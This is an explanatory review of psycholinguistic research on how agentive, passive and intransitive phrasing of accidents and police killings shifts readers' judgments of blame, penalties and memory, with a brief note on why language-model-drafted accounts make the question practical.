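# How AI-generated phrasing of events shifts human judgments of blame

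## How a sentence names or hides the person who acted

Anyone who reports an accident, a crime or a quarrel has to choose how to present the person who caused it. "She broke the vase" and "the vase broke" can describe the same event, but only the first mentions the person who did it. Psychologists call the way a message presents an event its framing. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, treats framing as unavoidable because every message has to take some form. Experimenters have asked whether readers blame a person more, ask for a heavier penalty or remember the event differently when the sentence mentions that person. The question now matters in practice because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, draft many accounts of who did what.

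### One event in five constructions

Linguists use the word "agent" for the person or thing that a sentence presents as doing the action. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, a writer of English can name the nurse at the start of the sentence as the agent, move her to the end, or leave her out.

| Construction | Example | What a reader can still know about who acted |
|---|---|---|
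| Agentive description | The nurse gave the patient the wrong dose. | The nurse did it. |
| Full passive | The patient was given the wrong dose by the nurse. | The nurse did it, though she comes last. |
| Agentless passive | The patient was given the wrong dose. | Somebody did it. |
| Intransitive description | The wrong dose went into the patient's drip. | Perhaps a person did it, perhaps a faulty pump. |
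| Nominalization | There was a dosing error. | Something went wrong, probably without anyone's meaning it to. |

In an agentive description, the agent is the subject of a transitive verb, one that takes an object. A passive makes the affected person the subject and either names the agent after "by" or omits it. An intransitive verb needs no agent. Some English verbs, such as "break", "topple" and "sink", can be transitive or intransitive, but "give" can't be used this way, so the fourth sentence needs a different verb. A nominalization turns the action into a noun, and the example here leaves out both the nurse and the patient.

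The agentless passive and the intransitive description both leave out the nurse, but readers process them differently. Mauner, Tanenhaus and Carlson (1992), in *Implicit Argument Inferences in On-Line Comprehension*, showed this with sentences about events such as a ship sinking. Students read each sentence word by word on a screen and pressed a button if it stopped making sense. "The ship was sunk to collect a settlement" is acceptable English, but "The ship sank to collect a settlement" is odd, because collecting a settlement requires someone with a purpose and the sentence doesn't imply anyone. In the first experiment, with 26 students, readers rejected the intransitive sentences more often from the verb of purpose ("collect") onward. In the second, with 40 students, agentless passives did as well as sentences that named one of the ship's owners. *Implicit Arguments in Sentence Processing*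 (1995), a later article with four experiments, adds that intransitives caused trouble only when their subject could not plausibly have had the purpose itself. So a reader of "the patient was given the wrong dose" has already inferred an unnamed person and can ask who it was. The grammar of "the wrong dose went into the drip" does not prompt that question, although a reader who knows hospitals may still ask it.

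Researchers sometimes conflate intransitives with agentless passives. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) compared agentive with intransitive descriptions of events, including a restaurant fire, and they note in a footnote that this contrast differs from active versus passive. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), a test of bias in language models, cites them for the claim that agentless passives reduce the responsibility readers see in an agent. That claim may be true, but it needs evidence from studies of passives.

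A passive doesn't prove that the writer has something to hide. In *Patient-related constraints on get- and be-passive uses in English*, Thompson, Ling and colleagues (2013) asked 24 people to retell short stories in which, for example, a thief attacks a cowboy. Participants retold the attack in the active voice 78% of the time when the story opened with the attacker, but only 46% of the time when it opened with the victim. Most of the other retellings in the second case were passives that still named the attacker. People often use a passive to keep talking about the same person, which is a good reason to write "the patient was given the wrong dose" in the patient's own file. Participants rarely left out the attacker, but a study of large text collections that Thompson and colleagues cite found that passives that don't name who acted are the most common kind.

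Nominalizations can hide more than passives do. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research on generative AI in higher education, used rough automatic rules to count 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent, and 1,152 nouns such as "governance", "verification" and "accountability". A sentence such as "Governance is needed" leaves open who convenes the meetings, who pays and who enforces the result. The study argues that the noun also suggests that responsibility exists somewhere, merely because the writer has named it. "The hospital has a dosing review process" could reassure a reader in the same way. But a nominalization can also include the agent, as "the nurse's dosing error" does. A separate term, agent omission, is therefore useful for any phrasing that leaves out a known agent, whatever the grammar.

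Being an agent is also a matter of degree. The linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 that agents tend to share a set of properties, now usually called proto-agent properties. Bender and Beller (2017), in *Agents and Patients in Physical Settings*, list five: willing involvement, sentience or perception, causing an event or a change in another participant, movement relative to that participant, and existence independent of the event. The nurse has the last four, but the first only in part, since she meant to give a dose but presumably not this one. The dose in "the wrong dose went into the patient's drip" moves and exists independently of the event, but has no will or perception. Position in the sentence also matters. In *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006), participants rated the subjects of transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects.

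Sentence structure does not always change what people judge to be the cause. Bender and Beller asked speakers of German and Tongan to assign causality in two scenes, wood floating on water and a man breaking a glass. Participants' answers about the wood and water shifted with the structure of the sentence, but they picked the man as the cause of the broken glass regardless of how the sentence was structured.

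### Cause, responsibility, blame and penalty

Even when readers know that the nurse did it, experimenters may ask them at least four different questions: who caused the harm, who is responsible for it, who is to blame, and what the penalty should be. A result for one question does not settle the others.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which compares the judgments of language models with those of people, distinguishes causation, responsibility and blame. In its framework, responsibility requires some causal involvement but also depends on control, on what the person could have known and on whether anyone forced her. Blame also depends on whether she deserves moral criticism after accounting for justifications and excuses. If a nurse gives an overdose because the pharmacy mislabeled the vial, she caused it, but few people would hold her responsible.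 If she skipped the label check because a doctor was shouting at her to hurry, she bears some responsibility but less blame than if she had skipped it out of boredom. A supervisor who left one nurse in charge of thirty beds might attract more blame than the nurse, even without having touched the syringe.

The penalty is what someone should pay or suffer. In experiments it is often a financial liability, the sum a participant says someone should pay for the damage. It does not always match blame. A hospital may owe full compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, and a careless nurse may owe nothing because no harm resulted.

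That last case fits a pattern reported in *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008). People judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the agent's mental state, but they judge blame and punishment by both the mental state and the causal link to the harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) adds that people also infer a bad state of mind from a bad outcome. A reader who learns that the patient died may think worse of the nurse's attention that morning than a reader who learns that the patient recovered.

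*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a path model of how people arrive at blame. An observer first notices that an event violated a norm, then asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If no agent did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. If an agent did, the observer asks whether they caused it intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer assigns little blame if the agent's reasons justify it and a great deal if they don't. For an unintentional act, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity). When a nurse misreads a label by accident, for example, blame depends on whether checking it was her job and whether she had time to do it.

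Malle and colleagues also hold that blame must be justified. People accept "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but someone who says that a particular person deserves blame has to support the claim with facts about that person.

In the psychologist Kelly Shaver's earlier account (1985), observers judge blame from much the same facts. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, an observer separates human action from impersonal causes, then considers whether the person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely, and finally allows for justifications and excuses. Foresight and coercion are more prominent in this account than in the path model, while obligation and capacity are less so.

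The five sentences about the nurse contain very little of the information that matters in either account. None of them gives her reasons, her duties or the state of the ward, and only "error" hints at a lack of intention. Their grammar mostly affects one early step in judging blame, which is working out whether an agent caused the event and who it was. A reader who cannot tell that a nurse was involved will obviously not blame her, but it is harder to see why a reader who knows she was involved would blame her more after one wording than after another.

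### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that readers blame a person less, or blame someone else, when the sentence doesn't tell them who acted. If missing information fully explains the effect, the effect should disappear once readers learn who acted and how from another sentence or a recording. Active sentences and full passives should also produce the same judgments, since they contain the same facts. Intransitive descriptions should lower blame more than agentless passives, because they don't even imply that someone acted.

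Another possibility is that readers infer the writer's opinion from the wording. Flusberg and colleagues describe how listeners assume that speakers choose their words for a reason. For example, a friend who says only that her blind date "was nice" implies that there won't be a second one. Similarly, a reader may take "the wrong dose went into the drip" as a sign that the writer, who presumably knows more, does not think the nurse was at fault. Such an inference can be reasonable. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and described it, and those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use transitive verbs, so their wording did reflect their opinion. If this explanation is right, the effect should be strong when the writer is well informed and honest, and it should shrink if readers learn that a coin toss decided between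 the two versions.

The remaining explanation is that readers picture the event differently although the facts are the same. To understand a text, people build a situation model, a mental scene of who is there and what happens. In Flusberg and colleagues' example of a car accident, people tend to imagine longer and more reckless motion when told that a car "was swerving" than when told that it "swerved". They suggest that an agentive description may likewise make the agent more prominent in the scene, which then shapes memory and judgment. If so, the effect should persist even when people know all the facts, and despite the coin toss. It should also appear when people later recall who did what.

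The three explanations are compatible, and a single experiment may involve all of them, but they call for different remedies. If readers lack information, naming the nurse once anywhere in the report supplies it. If they draw a misleading inference from the wording, they need to be told how the wording came about. If the problem is the picture the sentence creates in their minds, neither remedy will be enough, and someone has to rewrite the sentence.

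A reporter's fondness for the agentless passive affects only her own stories, but a single language model drafts text for a great many people, so a habit of its phrasing can recur in accounts from unrelated hospitals, newsrooms and police forces. Readers may also take that phrasing for neutral, because a language model has no obvious stake in the event, as a hospital press officer might. Flusberg and colleagues report that people resist a frame more when they find the speaker less credible, so text that seems impartial might meet less resistance. That is an extrapolation from research on human speakers, and one can argue the opposite. Readers who think that software produced the wording mechanically have less reason to see it as an opinion about the person described, and should then discount it. Whether they would then blame that person any differently depends on how much of the effect comes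 from inferring the writer's opinion and how much from the mental picture the wording creates.

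## Accidents in the laboratory: blame, fines and memory of who did it

The best-known experiments deal with accidents. Nobody in the stories means any harm, so participants must judge how careless a person was and how much that matters. In each of three studies, Fausey and Boroditsky gave people one of two written accounts of the same accident. One described the crucial moments agentively, as things the person did, and the other intransitively, as things that happened. Neither used the passive for those moments. Participants then judged how much to blame the person and how much that person should pay.

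### A fire in a restaurant

In the first study, 236 Stanford students read about Mrs. Smith, who stands up after dinner and starts a fire that spreads from her napkin to the tablecloth and then to the carpet. In the agentive version, "she flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle" and then "she toppled the candle". In the intransitive version, "her napkin flopped on the centerpiece candle" and "the candle toppled". The two versions use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and differ only in the construction around six verbs.

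Students who read the agentive version rated Mrs. Smith's blame at 4.83 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who read the intransitive version rated it at 4.01. Both groups also learned that the fire had cost the restaurant $1,500, which its insurance did not cover, and decided how much of this she should pay. The agentive group's average was $935, 36% more than the intransitive group's $689.

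Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Here d was 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for the payment. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen agentive reader would blame Mrs. Smith more than a randomly chosen intransitive reader would about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. That is a large effect for six verbs, though many intransitive readers still blamed her more than many agentive readers did.

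One commenter on *Never mind the conclusions, what's the evidence?* (2010), a post about this line of research on the linguistics blog Language Log, called the result "wholly unsurprising". The commenter argued that readers of an agentive text are told that the person did the damage, whereas readers of an intransitive text can't rule out that it happened without her. The story of Mrs. Smith does leave a little doubt of this kind. The candle topples as she reaches for the napkin, so most readers will suppose that she knocked it over, but a waiter could have bumped the table.

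The second study tested whether blame alone determines the payment. 179 students read one of the same two stories and learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs. Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. They then decided only what she should pay. The panel's rating mattered most. Students asked for $426 on average when the rating was low, $615 when it was in the middle and $974 when it was high. The wording also affected the payment, which averaged $731 after the agentive version and $578 after the intransitive one. This difference did not vary reliably with the panel's rating.

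Fausey and Boroditsky conclude that wording can affect the punishment even when it has no further effect on the verdict. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it held only the panel's opinion constant. The students didn't rate blame themselves, and one who read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" may have thought the panel too lenient and raised the payment to make up for it. A safer conclusion is that an official finding about blame does not cancel the effect of the wording.

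### An accident that people could watch

Readers of the intransitive story may blame Mrs. Smith less only because they are unsure what she did. If so, a video of the event should remove the difference in blame. For their third study, Fausey and Boroditsky chose an accident that millions had seen. At the end of the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, the singer Justin Timberlake reached across Janet Jackson and part of her costume came away, exposing her breast on national television. In his apology, Timberlake coined the phrase "wardrobe malfunction", a nominalization that does not mention him.

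The 589 paid online participants read either that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" or that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". In both versions, he reached across the front of Jackson's body. One group only read the account, another read it and then watched the last six seconds of the performance, and a third watched before reading. Nearly all participants already knew about the incident, and about two thirds had seen the video before.

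Participants divided 100% of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake received 38.8% after the agentive account and 30.5% after the intransitive one, while chance received 33.9% and 42.9% respectively. Jackson's share hardly changed. The wording therefore shifted blame between Timberlake and chance, as one would expect if grammar mostly affects whether people see an agent as the cause at all.

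Participants read in the question about money that the US broadcasting regulator had tried to fine the network CBS $550,000 and that a court had dismissed the fine. Perhaps for that reason, 57% of them would have fined Timberlake nothing. The average fine was still $88,818 after the agentive account and $57,989 after the intransitive one. Journalists often quote this 53% difference, which combines two smaller effects. Readers of the agentive account were more likely to fine him at all (46.7% against 38.5%), and those who did chose fines about 26% higher on average.

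Watching the video did not detectably change the effect of the wording, whether people watched it before or after reading, and neither did having seen the incident before the experiment. This is strong evidence that the effect isn't only due to people not knowing who acted. But six seconds of video can't show what Timberlake intended or how hard he pulled, so participants might have relied on the text for that, and "tore" suggests more force than a snap that "unfastened".

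Participants may also have inferred the writer's opinion from the wording, as Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge. They did not tell participants in any of the three studies that the versions were assigned at random.

There was also no neutral account for comparison, so the difference in blame could arise because agentive descriptions raise it, because intransitive descriptions lower it, or both.

### Verdicts at the Old Bailey

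Fausey and Boroditsky also looked for the pattern in the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which cover 197,745 trials between 1674 and 1913. The court convicted in 76% of cases whose records contain "broke it" and in 70% of those that contain "it broke". For "burned it" and "it burned", the conviction rates were 77% and 57%. When the charge was killing, the court convicted in 65% of cases with "killed" in the record and 56% of those with "died".

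Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that these figures can't show that wording swayed the court. Witnesses may have said "he burned it" more often in cases where he obviously had. The comparison of "killed" with "died" is weaker still, because the two verbs differ in meaning as well as in grammar. If everyone at a trial says only that the victim "died", the cause of death may be in dispute, and a court would have good reason to acquit.

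In 2008, petitioners asked a California court to change the title of a ballot measure, "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry". The judge refused and wrote that there is "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". The experiments on accidents suggest that transitive verbs can influence people's judgments, but this doesn't make the verbs prejudicial. If a woman did topple the candle, "she toppled the candle" is accurate, and one could equally object that "the candle toppled" favours her.

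### The same story again, and thirteen new ones

The result for Mrs. Smith was replicated in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies with adults in the United States, using the original story and a plan registered in advance. They also gave the story in Croatian to students in Croatia, with mixed results.

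*Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb on how agentive language affects blame for accidents, gives the effect sizes. Among the Americans, d was 0.58 for blame and 0.47 for the payment. The original values were 0.53 and 0.52, both in the conference paper and, according to Posavec, in the journal article, *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010). When a panel had already rated the blame, the Americans also asked for a higher payment after the agentive version. Among the Croatian students, d was only 0.18 for blame, and the wording had no reliable effect on the payment in either experiment.

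Tonković and colleagues added a question about how active a part Mrs. Smith played in the fire. In their first Croatian experiment, students who read the agentive version thought her more active, so they had noticed the difference in some way. In the second, students who read that version did not think her more active, which may be why the wording didn't change how much they thought she owed.

Another experiment in English also varied the race of the person who caused the accident. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, reported that both wording and race affected undergraduates' judgments of blame and liability. They found no significant interaction between the two, which suggests that wording matters to a similar extent whatever the person's race, although a small study can easily miss an interaction.

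Apart from the Super Bowl study, most of this evidence comes from a single story about a napkin and a candle. Posavec wrote thirteen new stories in Croatian to test whether the effect is more general, including one in which a red shirt ends up in a white wash and another in which a clumsy drone pilot injures a cyclist. Each story had an agentive and an intransitive version, and 462 people aged 18 to 30 read all thirteen stories, with a randomly chosen version of each. They rated blame on the same scale from 1 to 7 and then set a penalty that suited the story, such as a sum in euros or a number of days spent on a task.

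In four stories, people blamed the person significantly more after the agentive version. The drone story had the largest effect, with a d of 0.31, and the other three were around 0.2. Four significant results are more than one would expect from chance in thirteen tests, but only the drone story passed the stricter threshold Posavec calculated to account for the number of tests. In four of the other stories, average blame was slightly higher after the intransitive version. The simple average of all thirteen effect sizes is about 0.06, which is close to zero. The wording had no significant effect on the penalty in any story.

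The drone story may differ from the others because the drone can plausibly replace the pilot as the cause of the crash. In the intransitive version, the drone heads straight for a cyclist and crashes into his bicycle. A drone has more of the proto-agent properties than a shirt in a washing machine does. Posavec suggests that the intransitive version reduces the pilot's blame because readers can assign the cause to the drone, even though someone was clearly flying it. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but an experimenter could easily test it with pairs of stories that differ only in whether the object moves by itself.

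It's harder to explain why the effects were so much weaker in Croatian overall. Posavec recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts and through social media announcements that mentioned accidents, blame and punishment. Almost 40% of those who opened the questionnaire gave up before the end. Participants who read thirteen stories in a row also knew after the first one what questions to expect. But everyone read the same first story, about a freezer, and it showed no effect even though Posavec had given it six altered verbs to match the story of Mrs. Smith. Blame averaged 4.39 after the agentive version and 4.51 after the intransitive one.

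Tonković and colleagues propose that the effect depends on what speakers of a language normally say. In English it is normal to say "she broke the vase" even when it was an accident, so an intransitive description stands out and may suggest that the person is not really at fault. In a language whose speakers often describe accidents intransitively, the agentive description stands out and may suggest that the person is at fault. They suspect that this second effect is smaller, because people don't blame anyone very much for an accident to begin with.

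Posavec is sceptical, because blame was not always low in the new stories. Average blame ranged from 2.7 to almost 5.7, and all four significant effects were in stories with an average above 4. There is also no good data on how Croatian speakers usually describe accidents. Tonković and colleagues also suggested that Croatians may not expect a restaurant guest to pay for accidental damage, even if they think it was her fault. That could explain the lack of an effect on payment in the restaurant story, but not in thirteen others.

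Posavec recommends testing the thirteen stories on English speakers. If the effect appears in most of them, the difference probably has to do with language. If it doesn't, the Mrs. Smith story is probably unusual. Posavec also mentions one experiment with a different kind of accident. Birk and Kausel (2016) described a manager's mistake that led to unfair bonuses, and readers of the agentive version thought it more unfair and said they would be more likely to complain.

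Who is speaking also seems to matter. In a study by Wang and McGlone (2019), which Posavec also summarises, people read an apology from the person who had done the harm. They judged the behaviour less harmful and less intentional when the apology was agentive. People seem to give the culprit credit for an admission such as "I broke it".

### Remembering who did it

The researchers supplied the wording in all these experiments, so participants could read an opinion into it. Fausey and Boroditsky saw that they could avoid this problem by comparing speakers of different languages. If speakers of one language tend to describe accidents agentively and speakers of another do so less often, each group frames the event for itself.

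The two and their colleagues first tested whether English and Japanese speakers differ in this way. They showed silent videos of 16 small events to 58 English speakers and 22 Japanese speakers and asked what had happened. Each event had an intentional version and an accidental one. For example, a man snapped a pencil and looked satisfied in one video, and in the other the pencil broke while he was writing and he threw up his hands in surprise. Both groups described 97% of the intentional events agentively. English speakers described 69% of the accidents that way, compared with 52% for Japanese speakers.

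Next, 62 English-speaking and 70 Japanese-speaking students took a memory test in which they did not have to describe anything. They watched the videos, in which one of two men acted, and counted to ten. Then they saw a third man perform the same events and had to say which of the first two men had originally done each one. Guessing would be right half the time. Fausey and Boroditsky had already used almost the same test in 2008 to compare English speakers at Stanford, Spanish speakers in Chile and Spanish-English bilinguals in California, and Language Log examines the results in detail.

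| Group in the memory test | Accidents that such speakers described agentively | Recalled the right man, intentional events | Recalled the right man, accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 English speakers, Stanford | 79% | 80% | 82% |
| 87 Spanish speakers, Chile | 63% | 79% | 74% |
| 38 bilinguals, California | 73% in English, 63% in Spanish | 76% | 69% |
| 62 English speakers, Stanford | 69% | 72% | 73% |
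| 70 Japanese speakers, Tokyo | 52% | 70% | 66% |

In both studies, the groups remembered the men in the intentional events about equally well. For accidents, English speakers scored seven or eight percentage points higher than the Spanish speakers in Chile or the Japanese speakers. This makes it unlikely, for instance, that the Japanese students simply paid more attention to the background and less to people, because they should then have done worse on intentional events as well.

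The differences are small, however, and the evidence for the Japanese one is thin. The gap for accidents was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on the more common two-sided test. The memory task was also designed to detect small differences. In pilot work for the Spanish study, students who had to wait longer than a count of ten performed no better than chance, so it is hard to know how much of the difference would remain after the weeks or months before a witness testifies.

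Language Log objects that these experiments don't separate the effect of language from that of culture, or even the choice of university. Stanford students may be more interested in liability for accidents than students in Chile. Half of the bilinguals did the experiment in each language, which could have helped separate these effects, but the 2008 paper does not report their memory results by language. The Japanese comparison has a similar problem, as the researchers acknowledge. If people in Japan consider it polite to look away when someone has an embarrassing accident, they would remember less about that person regardless of Japanese grammar.

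To test whether language itself affects memory, the same researchers had 65 English speakers listen to 24 sentences, either all agentive ("He burned the toast") or all intransitive ("The toast burned"), and click on a matching picture for each. The participants then took the memory test, which involved different actions. Among the 60 whose data could be used, those who had heard agentive sentences identified the right man 78% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had heard intransitive sentences. The two groups did about equally well on a test of memory for objects.

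This design avoids two problems with the blame experiments, because a sentence about toast contains no information about who popped a balloon and can't reveal anyone's opinion of him. If the difference is real, agentive sentences probably draw people's attention to agents in general, which fits the idea that wording changes how people picture an event. But the result again depends on a one-sided test. One commenter on Language Log also suggested that students, who are practised at guessing what an exam will cover, may have taken the many sentences about people as a hint about what they would be tested on.

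Language Log, using similar figures from the 2008 paper, points out that the intransitive sentences seem to have produced most of the effect on memory. Stanford students who had heard no sentences identified the right man 81% of the time, compared with 78% after agentive sentences and 72% after intransitive ones. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but these numbers are consistent with Tonković and colleagues' suggestion that in English the intransitive description stands out.

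None of these experiments tested people's memory for an event after they read an account of that same event, as someone reading a news story or a police report would. They also tested only memory for who did it, though for judging blame it's at least as important to remember that someone didn't mean to do it. The linguist Luna Filipović, whose work Posavec reviews, found that Spanish speakers remember better than English speakers whether an event was intentional or accidental. Spanish has a construction that marks an action as accidental, and its speakers may pay more attention to that distinction because they use it every day.

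Translation can erase this distinction. Filipović describes a police interview in Northern California in which a Spanish-speaking suspect said "se me cayó", roughly "it happened to me that she fell", about someone he had been carrying on a staircase. The interpreter translated this as "I dropped her", which is natural English even for an accident. The officer took it as an admission of guilt.

Researchers can better isolate the effect of language by randomly assigning which language bilinguals use. In *Language Shapes Blame and Victimhood in Bilinguals’ Autobiographical Memory*, Toskos Dils asked Spanish-English bilinguals to write in one language or the other about two accidents from their own lives, then rate how far they had been to blame and how far they had been victims. Toskos Dils concluded that the language affected both ratings. Because both groups contained the same kind of people,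 differences between universities can't explain this. But speaking Spanish may also remind bilinguals of the family and customs they associate with it, so even this method doesn't fully separate language from culture.

### From judgment to wording

People who describe an event in their own words have usually formed some opinion of it already. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* (2023), Parla Buyruk and Lera Boroditsky had participants watch an event in which a person caused damage intentionally or by accident, or was only a bystander. Participants then described what had happened, said whether they thought it was intentional, and decided how much the person should pay. They used more transitive verbs when they thought the outcome was intentional, and those who gave agentive descriptions tended to ask for higher payments.

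The published abstract gives no figures, and the link between description and payment is a correlation. Someone who watches a man smash a vase on purpose will probably say "he smashed it" and want him to pay, even if the wording has no effect on the amount. The evidence would be stronger if two people who saw the same event, and agreed it was an accident, asked for different payments depending on the verb they had used. An experiment that assigned the verb to them would be stronger still.

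Researchers who study customer complaints assume that opinions shape wording. In *Passive Voice*, Sepehri, Duclos and Berger (2022) investigated whether customers' use of the passive in complaints reveals who they think is responsible. If it does, the grammar of a complaint could help a company tell whom the customer blames, even if the customer never says.

Wording can both express a judgment and influence one. A witness who thinks Mrs. Smith was careless says "she toppled the candle". An insurance clerk who wasn't there reads the sentence, thinks worse of her than if it had said "the candle toppled", and writes his own report in the same terms. The clerk may have learned something true from the verb, but he can't tell whether the witness disliked Mrs. Smith, was speaking through an interpreter, or just used the most common English construction.

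## News reports of police killings and traffic crashes

Most people who follow the news, like the insurance clerk, know an event only from someone else's account. In 2021, a Los Angeles police officer fired during a confrontation with a suspect, and the bullet went through a wall and killed Valentina Orellana-Peralta, a 14-year-old girl in a dressing room. The department tweeted that an officer-involved shooting had "occurred", that one of the officer's rounds had penetrated the wall, and that officers had found a girl "who was struck by gunfire". Readers could infer that the officer shot her, but the department did not say so directly. The journalist Radley Balko calls this style the "exonerative tense". In *Officer-Involved*, which opens with this tweet, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) measured how common such phrasing is in US television news and whether it changes what people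 think of the officer.

### Television news from 2013 to 2019

The researchers obtained closed captions of television news from 948 stations and matched them to two databases, one of killings by police and one of gun deaths in general. They kept a story if it aired within seven days of the death and mentioned the victim's name or the address of the shooting. This left 192,944 stories, with 466,636 sentences describing 5,759 police killings and 7,943 killings by civilians.

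Software then coded the sentences in three steps. It first found all the words in a story that refer to the same person, so that a name, "the man" and "he" count as one victim. It then used semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom, to pick out the verbs of killing and shooting, the person who fired and the person who died. Finally, it checked each sentence for passives, nominalizations such as "officer-involved shooting", missing agents and the intransitive verb "die". A sentence can count under several of these. "A man was killed", for example, is passive and has no agent.

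Some phrasing of this kind appears in any crime report, so a count for police killings alone would mean little. Killings by civilians provide a comparison, but only if the journalist could have said who did it in both cases. When police kill a person, reporters usually know at least that an officer fired. After many other shootings, nobody knows who fired, and reporters may only be able to write "a man was shot last night". Moreno-Medina and colleagues therefore kept only civilian killings with an identified suspect and, for their main analysis, only stories that named the suspect. This rule could have made coverage of civilians look more direct than it is, because a journalist who names a suspect may do so in a sentence like "Smith shot her". But journalists mostly gave the name in a separate sentence, and the results hardly changed when the researchers dropped every sentence that contained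 a suspect's name.

About 36% of the sentences about police killings contained at least one of the four kinds of phrasing, compared with 29% of those about civilian killings. (The paper's introduction gives these figures as 35.6% and 28.8% of stories, but its tables count sentences.) The gap was 7.4 percentage points when the researchers compared coverage on the same station and adjusted for the victim's age, sex and race. It was 12 points in the opening sentences of stories, which viewers are most likely to notice. Newspapers showed a similar pattern, except that they used nominalizations more often for civilian killings.

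These totals overstate how often the news leaves out the officer, because they include full passives such as "a man was killed by a police officer". Sentences with no explicit agent made up 27% of those about police killings and 25% of those about civilian killings, a gap of 3.4 points after adjustment. More than half of the overall gap therefore comes from sentences that do mention the shooter, most of them full passives. In opening sentences, leaving out the agent accounts for more of the gap, about 7 of the 12 points.

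### Four versions of one killing

An experiment in March 2022 tested how people respond to each kind of phrasing. Each of 2,402 adults in the United States read one of four versions of a headline and four sentences about a real police killing, with the man and the city made anonymous. Some participants in each group also read that the man "was reportedly armed". At the end, participants retold the story in their own words, and two assistants who did not know which version each person had read coded half of the retellings. The last three columns of the table give the results.

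| Version | Headline, shortened | Wrote that an officer shot or killed someone | Used the active voice | Left out the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A police officer killed a 52-year-old man | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| Full passive | A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Agentless passive | A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting | 90% | 46% | 19% |
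| Intransitive | A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting | 76% | 38% | 29% |

Participants who read either of the two versions without an explicit agent were 9 percentage points (13%) less likely to hold the officer morally responsible for the death than those who read the active version. Their support was also 7% lower for penalties from the police department and 8% lower for legal penalties. The full passive had no significant effect on any of these judgments.

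Participants who read that the man was reportedly armed were also 9 points less likely to hold the officer morally responsible. Leaving out the officer therefore shifted this judgment about as much as a fact that many people would consider a justification. But the weapon had a much larger effect on support for penalties, reducing it by 19% for departmental penalties and 22% for legal ones. As the researchers had predicted, wording had larger effects in the stories that did not mention a weapon, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

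A drop of 9 points is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.2, less than half the effect on blame in the story of Mrs. Smith. The smaller figure is probably a better guide for anyone planning a test with realistic news text.

Unlike Fausey and Boroditsky's experiments, this one tested passives. It suggests that leaving out the agent matters more than using the passive, as the missing-information explanation predicts. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the full passive has no effect. In the stories without a weapon, it seemed to lower judgments of responsibility slightly, though the difference was mostly not significant.

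The two versions that had an effect both contain the phrase "officer-involved shooting", so they differ from the others in more than grammar. The researchers had a good reason to include the phrase, since readers of "a man was killed" would not know that the police were there. But it leaves unclear who fired and, strictly speaking, even whether the officer was the person shot. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of grammar from the effect of missing information.

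In their retellings, 90% of those who read the agentless passive still wrote that an officer had shot or killed someone, almost as many as after the active version. Moreno-Medina and colleagues conclude that the agentless passive probably changed how readers reacted to the facts rather than which facts they took in. However, the share who named the officer as the shooter was 16 percentage points lower after the intransitive version than after the active one, so some of those readers had missed the central fact. These figures may overstate what people learned from the story, because before retelling it they had answered questions about the officer's responsibility and about penalties, which made it fairly obvious who did it.

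Readers may also have guessed at the writer's opinion. Those who read the vaguer versions were less likely to feel that the story portrayed the officer negatively, especially if it did not mention a weapon. Police departments use the phrase "officer-involved shooting", so a reader who recognises it may suspect that the police or a sympathiser wrote the account. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding to every version the same later sentence stating that the officer fired the fatal shot. Any remaining effect could not come from doubt about who fired it.

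### How phrasing passes from one account to the next

When participants retold the story minutes after reading it, their wording reflected its grammar. Use of the active voice fell by 14 percentage points after the full passive, 27 after the agentless passive and 35 after the intransitive version. The full passive therefore changed how people described the killing without detectably changing whom they held responsible. The intransitive version is more worrying because 29% of its readers retold the killing without an agent, so anyone who heard the story from them would know even less about who fired than they did.

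Journalists seem to adopt the phrasing of police accounts in a similar way. Moreno-Medina and colleagues searched the websites of the 25 largest police departments for official accounts of shootings and found usable ones for six cities, including Los Angeles, Houston and Philadelphia. They matched these to television coverage of 60 killings. A television sentence about a killing was about 22 percentage points more likely to lack an explicit agent when every sentence about the killing in the police account lacked one than when none did. The difference was 27 points for stations in the department's own media market and 18 points for stations elsewhere.

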